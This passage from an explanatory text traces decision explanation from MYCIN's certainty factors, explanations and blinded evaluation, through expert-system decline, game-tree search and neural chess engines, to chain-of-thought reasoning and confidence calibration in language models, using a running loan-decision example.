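The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The developers added these numbers because the doctors who supplied the rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest one and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If the doctor is only 0.8 certain that the organism grows without oxygen, the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined factor is

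x + y × (1 − x).

A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would therefore raise 0.48 to about 0.69.

Many of MYCIN's certainty factors reflected what was at stake as well as how likely a conclusion was, so nobody could check their calibration as if they were probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's developers, gives the example of a rule about burned patients. The rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so that MYCIN would not neglect it when choosing a drug. The formula for combining factors also pushes totals towards 1 quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if they all depend on the same underlying fact in different forms. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas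 for combining them.

MYCIN's advice depended little on the exact values of its certainty factors. In 1979, two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten test cases after rounding every factor to 0, 0.5 or 1. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One drug often covers several organisms, so a doctor can treat a patient correctly without knowing which organism is responsible.

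### Asking the program why

A doctor could reply to one of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the goal it was working on (the organism's category), three facts it had already established, and the rule that would combine them with the answer. A second WHY moved one level up, to the rule that would use the category to identify the organism. HOW moved down, from a fact to its source. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the Gram stain, it cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

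MYCIN built these replies from a *history tree*, which recorded every goal, every rule it tried, and, for each rule that failed, the condition that was not met. It could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, it reported that it had never tried a rule for streptococcus because the rule required a round organism and this one was not round.

### The blinded evaluation

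An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had gone well, but the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) removed that source of bias. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs for each case from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

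| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
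| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but by only two ratings over the best faculty member. The statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score alone. It did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. With ten cases, it is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as they did.

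The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and four judges would have done the same. The other four rated the choice unacceptable because they wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism. When judges' standards differ like this, no prescriber can get close to 100% approval.

MYCIN also recommended few drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients missed no organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's performance partly to its thoroughness, since it does not overlook a rare disease once somebody has entered it. They left open whether doctors would accept the program and whether patients would benefit. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

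### What the rules left out

MYCIN's explanations seemed good enough to teach from, so the project tried to use them to train medical students. The attempt showed how much the explanations left out. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8, which exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this reason, so a student who asked why could see the rule and the goal it served, but not why it was a good rule. The omission matters in an emergency, when a doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth might reasonably break the rule to save a child's life.

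Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical evidence. One rule applied only to alcoholic patients over 17. The rule's writers included the age limit because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, and it kept MYCIN from asking the doctor whether a child was one. The limit looked like medical evidence, so a student reading the rule could easily conclude that the risk from alcohol begins at 18. The order of MYCIN's questions was also uninformative, since it often depended on the order in which people had typed in the rules.

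Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or offered reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. The developers, then, had not simply forgotten to write the reasons down. The reasons physicians did remember were not always true. For example, medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection. Biologists had since discredited that explanation, but the rule still worked.

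Clancey wrote a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's rules as steps in the course of an infection, such as how the organism enters the body and how it reaches the brain. That improved the explanations, but Clancey doubted that MYCIN should reason through those steps, because doctors usually cannot observe them and instead infer them from the diagnosis. Clancey later concluded, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), that such justifications are design notes that help people interpret and improve a rule later, but do not prove it correct.

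### Why expert systems declined

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the work of getting rules from experts *knowledge engineering*. He explained that it was hard because much of an expert's knowledge consists of good guesses that no textbook contains, and the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". An engineer has to draw this knowledge out by watching the expert work through many specific cases.

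Writing the rules could go quickly in a narrow field. Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers took MYCIN's inference engine, removed the rules about infections, and wrote 55 new ones from 100 cases in less than 50 hours with one expert. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched the expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact the match had to be. The expert was sometimes surprised and frustrated during the work, because the rules had gaps and some wrong diagnoses followed logically from them.

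Larger systems were much harder to keep up to date. The computer manufacturer DEC used a forward-chaining system, XCON, to work out which components each customer's order needed. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 12 rule changes per working day, and each one could interact with thousands of other rules. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

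Expert systems were also *brittle*, meaning that they could fail badly just outside the cases their authors had foreseen. McCarthy (1996) pointed out that MYCIN, if told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needs treatment too, but a program acting without a physician would leave it untreated.

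These weaknesses only partly explain the industry's collapse. Most commercial systems of the mid-1980s had fallen out of use by 1992, though many had met their technical and financial goals. They fell out of use because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, or the company had changed its priorities. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), participants also blamed management, poor revenue models, a lack of standards and the complexity of the products. They noted that other software had absorbed much of the technology, such as products that let companies manage their business rules.

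### Law written as code

Rules still suit decisions that have to follow a published text, such as those on taxes and benefits. The French parliament has simulators based on OpenFisca, an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits from legislation written as code. *From Paris*, in the newsletter modparl, describes one that lets members of parliament change a figure in the law on local funding and immediately see the effect on all 36,000 French municipalities. A predictor fitted to past payments would be a poor substitute, because no payments have yet been made under the changed law.

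The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) observes that public authorities, service providers and software vendors usually each translate the same law into code separately, which leads to duplication and inconsistent results. It warns that governments could lose control over the legal logic behind automated decisions as AI takes over more state functions. Developers have begun to pair language models with rule engines and solvers.

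Code is unambiguous because its programmer picked one reading of the law or policy, and a court might pick another. For example, a policy against lending to people with "recent arrears" is presumably meant to have a time limit, but rule 2 of the lending rules above counts any missed payment in the file, however old. Publishing the code at least lets people find the discrepancy. Advocates of writing laws as code sometimes promise too much. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission initiative on digital public services, suggests that governments can "eliminate ambiguities" this way, but another of its articles describes how several teams interpret a law on its way into software, with unintended consequences.

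### Searching ahead

Rules like MYCIN's specify what to conclude from a situation. A *search* program works out what would happen after each possible action and compares the results. Board games suit this method well because their rules determine exactly which position follows each move.

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and its opponent then has two possible replies. The program scores the four end positions from its own point of view, with higher scores being better:

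| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 |
| A | A2 | −4 |
| B | B1 | +1 |
| B | B2 | 0 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Move A is therefore worth −4 and move B is worth 0, so the program plays B. Programmers call this *backing up* the values. In general,

value of a move = the lowest score among the opponent's replies,

and the program picks the move with the highest value. A program that averaged the scores would still prefer B here (0.5 against −0.5), but one that looked only at the best outcome would play A and lose.

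The program can save work by *pruning*. If it examines B first, it has a move that guarantees at least 0. If it then finds that A2 leads to −4, it can drop move A without scoring A1, because A is worth at most −4 whatever A1's score. The search tree would then contain no value for A1, but the decision would be the same.

In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead three moves for each side would produce about 1.8 billion end positions, and most games last far longer. So a program has to stop searching at some point and estimate who is winning. Early programs did this with formulas written by people, such as adding up the value of the remaining pieces. Today's strongest programs use learned predictors. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) explains that the chess engine Stockfish 16 scores positions with a small, fast neural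 network, trained on the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

### Chess with and without search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, relied on its network even more. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. For any position, its network gives a probability to each legal move (the *policy*) and estimates the result of the game (the *value*). AlphaZero combines the network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds the tree one position at a time:

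1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network on that position to get its value and its move probabilities.
3. Add this value to the running average of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.
4. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

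A move is "promising" if its average value so far is high, or if the network favours it and the search has rarely tried it. A common form of the score is

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2. After 40 tries, A has had 30 with an average value of 0.1, and B has had 10 with an average of 0.2. With c = 1.5, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.37, so the search tries B next. The network preferred A at first, but the results of looking ahead are turning the search towards B.

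In 2018, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and an earlier version of Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so better predictions made up for a much smaller search.

The network can also play without search, by choosing the move with the highest probability or the one that leads to the position with the best value. Ruoss and colleagues compared these versions with the version that searches in a tournament between programs. With 400 rounds of search per move, AlphaZero had an Elo rating of about 2,500. Without search, the network was still strong, but its rating stayed below 2,000, so it could expect at most about one point from 20 games against the version with search.

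Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a model could play chess by prediction alone. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the model scores each legal move in a single pass, without computing the opponent's replies, and plays the one with the highest score.

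The model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. It was rated about 2,300 in the tournament between programs, well above AlphaZero without search but below AlphaZero with search and below Stockfish, which was rated about 2,700. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the Lichess rating does not mean the model would beat AlphaZero with search.

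Despite its success, the model still depends on search, because it learned from training examples that Stockfish produced by searching. It also receives only the current position, so it cannot detect repetition, which matters because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times.

A predictor can be better than search at judging features that take many moves to matter. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network, CF-240M, that recognises *fortresses*, positions in which the weaker side cannot win but the stronger side cannot break through. A search engine can keep counting the stronger side's extra pieces as an advantage because nothing in the moves it examines shows that they are useless. In one such position, CF-240M finds the only move that draws and correctly rates the game as even. In another, it advances a pawn to trap a rook, but not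 if the researchers remove the enemy pawn that makes the trap work. The paper also reports matching earlier grandmaster-level transformers with one thirtieth of the computation by better representing how the squares relate to each other.

### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays in a single pass builds no explicit search tree, but it may still compute something like one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board, so they could examine squares that become important only later in the line.

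The researchers first replaced the internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where a future move would land often sharply reduced the probability of the correct first move. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate model that reads the network's internal values. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

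The probe alone would be weak evidence, since a network can contain information it never uses. The first experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the network's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues present their results as an existence proof. They tested selected puzzles, so the results cannot show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Later studies found that this look-ahead is deeper but less dependable than the first results suggested. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varied greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network favours the correct move in its middle layers but no longer does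 by the final layer. The look-ahead still works in these puzzles, but preferences learned from other games override it. For example, the network may reject a winning sacrifice because giving up a piece is usually bad.

It is much harder to find out why such a network made a move than why a search engine did. A search engine can print its search tree, whereas researchers needed months of experiments on carefully chosen puzzles to establish that look-ahead affected the network's moves at all.

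### What a derivation or a search tree guarantees

A rule derivation and a full search tree are faithful in a way that few other explanations are. Anyone with the program can rerun it on the same case and get the same steps, provided that it uses no random numbers or has stored them. They can also change one fact and see what follows. The applicant can therefore find out for certain whether removing the missed payment would reverse the refusal, whereas the SHAP values in the previous section could lead them to the wrong answer.

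The guarantee covers only the procedure. In the loan derivation, every step is valid, but line 2 records a mistake by the bank. In the search example, the program chose B because it scored the position after B2 as 0. If the true value is −6, because the opponent has a winning attack that the scoring network missed, then A was the better move. The tree would still show correctly that the program compared −4 with 0, but it contains no reasons for the 0, which a learned predictor produced in a single pass.

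A complete record can also be too long to read. AlphaZero examines 60,000 positions per second, or 3.6 million in a minute. People who analyse games with an engine therefore look at the *principal variation*, the line of best play for both sides. It is an accurate extract from the tree, but it leaves out the alternatives the program rejected, and players often want to know exactly what was wrong with one of those.

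An explicit record makes some errors easier to correct. A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could find the rule responsible, and an engineer could change that rule without retraining anything. Omissions are harder to find because a derivation lists only the rules that exist. In McCarthy's cholera case, each line of the derivation could be true and each rule medically sound, but the patient would die because nobody had written a rule about replacing lost fluids. To discover the gap, somebody would have to know more about cholera than the rules covered, or compare the program's advice with what happened to patients.

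## Language models that write steps before answering

A language model can use the note in the loan file without a rule about corrected entries. It can write out what the note implies, then base its answer on both the file and what it wrote.

For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. The answer comes last, and the software picks its tokens in the same way.

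Because of the random draws, the same question can lead to different chains of thought. For a question x, a chain c and an answer a, the overall probability of the answer is

p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(a | x, c),

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write. Suppose that 60% of the chains for the loan file take the note into account, after which the model approves with probability 0.95. The other 40% ignore it, after which the model approves with probability 0.05. The overall probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. In reality there are far too many possible chains to add up, and a single run draws only one of them.

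### From prompting to training

The method began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems with the working written out before a new problem. One problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Including the working more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

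Wei and colleagues then varied the examples to find out why this worked. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than giving no steps, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and their position before the answer. Writing only an equation helped with one-step and two-step problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the wording was too complicated to turn directly into an equation.

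The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers read 50 chains of steps that led one large model to a right answer and found faulty reasoning in only two. Of 50 chains that led it to a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step.

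Developers now train models to write such chains without examples in the prompt. A model trained to write a long chain before it answers is called a *reasoning model*. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) was an early one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the usual training method, reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes several chains and answers for the same question.
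2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more probable and those of the others less probable.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before any rescaling. People don't have to write worked solutions, but the reward ignores the quality of the steps. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article about the work of Damani and colleagues, points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning.

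This training suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Loan decisions are harder to train on because the bank learns the outcome only for loans it approved, and a sensible loan can still default. How a model handles the note therefore probably depends more on skills learned on other tasks than on practice with loan files.

### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next. A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers of sequential computation in a single pass, regardless of input length. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the first layer, so a result from the end of one pass is available at the start of the next.

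This helps when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and somebody swaps the cups two at a time:

| Positions swapped | Ball's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

To fill in a row, the model needs only the position in the row above and the current swap. If it writes down each position, it can repeat this small task until the list ends. Without writing them down, it has to work out the final position from the whole list in a single pass, using a fixed number of layers.

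Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, by writing down each state, a transformer can solve every problem that a *finite automaton* can solve. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states, like the five possible positions of the ball. In the proof, the transformer looks up the next input symbol, combines it with the state it has just written, and writes the new state. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 steps.

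Without written steps, a transformer can't track the ball through arbitrarily long lists unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, can take majority votes, and don't grow too fast as the input gets longer.

The gain from writing steps depends on how their number grows with the input length n. If it grows only as the logarithm of n, transformers gain little or nothing. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, place such transformers in TC⁰, the same class as transformers that write no steps. With a number of steps proportional to n, transformers can simulate any finite automaton. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve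 in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved that this class is larger than TC⁰, although theorists believe it is.

These results concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. To prove what transformers can do, they also assume a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier tokens) and a slightly modified normalisation step. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist but do not show that training will find them.

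The theorems also have little bearing on short inputs. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,000 swaps this takes about ten rounds, and a network with dozens of layers could in principle do them all in one pass. Some problems that look serial are easier still. Wei and colleagues tested models on whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count flips in parallel. A loan decision involves only a handful of dependent steps, so the theory gives no reason to think a single pass couldn't handle it.

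### What a chain does with the note

Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's file, its risk formula and its cut-off of 0.167. The model might write that the note blames the bank for the missed payment, so the count of missed payments should be zero. The formula then gives a default probability of 0.14, which is below the cut-off, so the model approves the loan.

An equally persuasive false note would lead to the same decision, because nothing in the file contradicts it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much different sources influence the answers of four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning on and off. Sources with a spurious method had almost no influence, but sources with spurious figures had about as much as those with a plausible method. This was true in both modes, so reasoning neither caused nor corrected the models' susceptibility to spurious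 figures.

The bank could have the model look up the payment record to guard against false notes, but the model might not do so. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning made a model less likely to use its tools. In one, the model tried to do a calculation in its written steps and gave a confident wrong answer, whereas without reasoning it ran the code it needed. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it. A safer design would check the payment record automatically whenever a note disputes it.

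### Tasks on which steps help

The early evidence showed large benefits on a narrow range of tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chains of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this difference as a success, because a chain uses more computation and they thought a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount.

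Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The chains mainly helped models carry out calculations. Models did better still when they translated the problem into formal steps and a conventional solver carried out those steps. In the loan case, this suggests having the model interpret the note and an ordinary program calculate the risk.

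Sprague and colleagues mostly studied models that were prompted to write steps. Training on checkable answers has since made the chains of steps much longer, but similar kinds of task seem to benefit. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. Reasoning brought little or no benefit in 72 of the benchmark's domains, including simple factual questions.

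Reasoning may help more by making good attempts more common than by rescuing failing ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated a model's chance of success at each step of its response. With reasoning switched on, the share of responses with a high chance throughout rose from 24% to 61%. The paper's interpretation is that the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the chance would also be high from the start if the model still needed the steps and reliably wrote good ones.

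### Tasks on which steps hurt

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which writing steps before answering hurts a model's performance. They started from psychology experiments in which thinking in words made people perform worse. They expected the same of models only where models share the relevant human limitation, such as the difficulty of describing a face precisely in words.

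In one task, models saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often do this without being able to say how. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out steps first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse with steps, scoring 65.9% without them and 67.7% with them. On a subset of the problems, o1-preview, which writes steps before answering, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. These are different models, so the steps may not explain the whole gap.

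All six vision models that Liu and colleagues tested became worse at recognising faces when they wrote steps. In another task, a model had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. When it wrote steps, it needed up to 331% more passes through the examples. Explaining examples also leads people to look for broad rules, which slows their learning when there are exceptions.

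The preprint of *Mind Your Step (by Step)* found no harm from writing steps before answering on three tasks where models do not share the human limitation. For example, people can make worse choices after deliberating over many features, plausibly because they cannot keep them all in mind, but a model has the whole list in its input. The final version (2025) reports a mix of gains, losses and no change on these tasks.

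Many current models let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters, which allows a cleaner comparison. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison on tasks about individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on some of them with reasoning on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really wants, but could hurt on questions about everyday physics, where further steps sometimes led the model from a right first answer to a wrong one.

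Longer chains also give errors more chances to build up. If each step is 99% likely to be right and the model never corrects itself, a ten-step chain is entirely right 90% of the time, but a 100-step chain only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work that uses this kind of error accumulation to explain why accuracy first rises and then falls as chains get longer. In that work, the best length was shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limited attention capacity.

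Models also tend to write reasoning chains that are too long for simple problems and too short for complex ones, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

Harder questions may lead to both longer chains and more wrong answers, so a link between the two does not prove that length causes the errors. Experiments that limit the length are more informative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they reasoned at length, and capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem. They also often started from one of the answer options and looked for a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and only then match their conclusion to the options.

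### Confidence after one chain

Written steps can make a model's probabilities less reliable even when they make its answers more accurate. If the steps conclude that a bank should refuse a loan, the model is almost certain to write "refuse" next. The probability of that token then mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the steps, rather than whether it is right.

Suppose the bank runs the model ten times on the same file. Seven chains end in refusal and three in approval, each with a probability of 0.97 for its own answer. A bank that runs the model once sees 0.97 whichever answer it gets. The average probability of refusal over the ten chains is

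0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03 ≈ 0.69.

Averaging an answer's probability across sampled chains gives an estimate of p(a | x), the probability of answer a given input x, summed over all possible chains. If 70% of runs choose refusal and 30% choose the alternative, and refusal has a 0.69 chance of being the right decision, a single run will be right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.31), although it assigns 97% probability to its answer.

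The example describes a possible cause of overconfidence, but researchers have to test how much it explains. If this explanation is correct, the probability of the final answer should rise as the model writes the chain, whether or not that answer is right. Deleting the conclusion from the chain should also remove much of the overconfidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested both predictions on models that answer questions about images.

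Their results support the explanation. Answer probabilities rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. The researchers also scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 without a chain and 0.141 with one. When they masked every mention of the final answer in the chain and recalculated its probability, the score rose to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The score measures ranking, so a high score would not guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated.

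The evidence from text is less clear. Damani and colleagues examined a reasoning model that answered 63% of questions correctly on a reading test. The probability of its answer tokens had a calibration error of 0.36, about what a model would get if it were nearly certain every time. They, too, attribute this to the model's tendency to commit to an answer during its chain. But the probabilities were still somewhat informative, since a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 72% of right-wrong pairs.

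Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a related model in which the first few tokens fix a hypothesis and later ones mostly support it. They predicted that calibration would eventually worsen as chains lengthened. But in their small test of Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, calibration error was lowest with the longest chains.

Length alone does not seem to cause overconfidence. Welch and colleagues found that longer chains were associated with lower confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the same for models' stated confidence on tasks with several correct solutions. Models that wrote short chains remained highly confident as the tasks got harder, while models that wrote long ones became less confident.

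A coherent chain of reasoning is not a reliable sign of a right answer either. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used software to detect contradictions between consecutive sentences in the chains of seven models on four benchmarks. They found no statistically significant correlation between coherence and accuracy across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

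Agreement between several chains is often a better guide than the answer probability from one chain. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems, Welch and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers scored 0.684 on their ranking scale, against 0.219 for that probability. Agreement scored lower on photographs of pet breeds, at 0.264 with chains and 0.525 without them.

Sampling ten chains also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. To reduce this, *Learning When to Sample* (2026) calculates the probability of each answer option after every sentence of the first chain. A second, learned model uses the changes in these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and the system samples more chains only if that estimate is too low. But more chains cannot help if they all make the same mistake, as when a false note leads to the same wrong decision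 in all ten.

### Rewarding calibration in training

The right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A wrong answer costs the same whether the model says it is 50% or 99% confident. Damani and colleagues therefore had the model state a confidence q after its answer, and added a Brier penalty to the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.97, its expected reward is about 0.42. If it states 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49. In general, when the answer has a probability p of being right, the best policy is to state p, and the expected reward is then p². Because p² is larger for more probable answers, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

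Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log loss would cause the same problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

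The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
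| Base model only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the MIT article, co-author Isha Puri says that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. That is true on the six other datasets. On HotpotQA itself, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model gave more right answers. But the remaining error equals the share of answers that were wrong, as it would if the model claimed near-certainty every time.

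The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to reflect did. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. An average error of 0.21 is still large for a bank whose decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.167. On some of these tasks, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question in different runs, with confidences that added up to more than 1.

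## Language models that return probabilities without text

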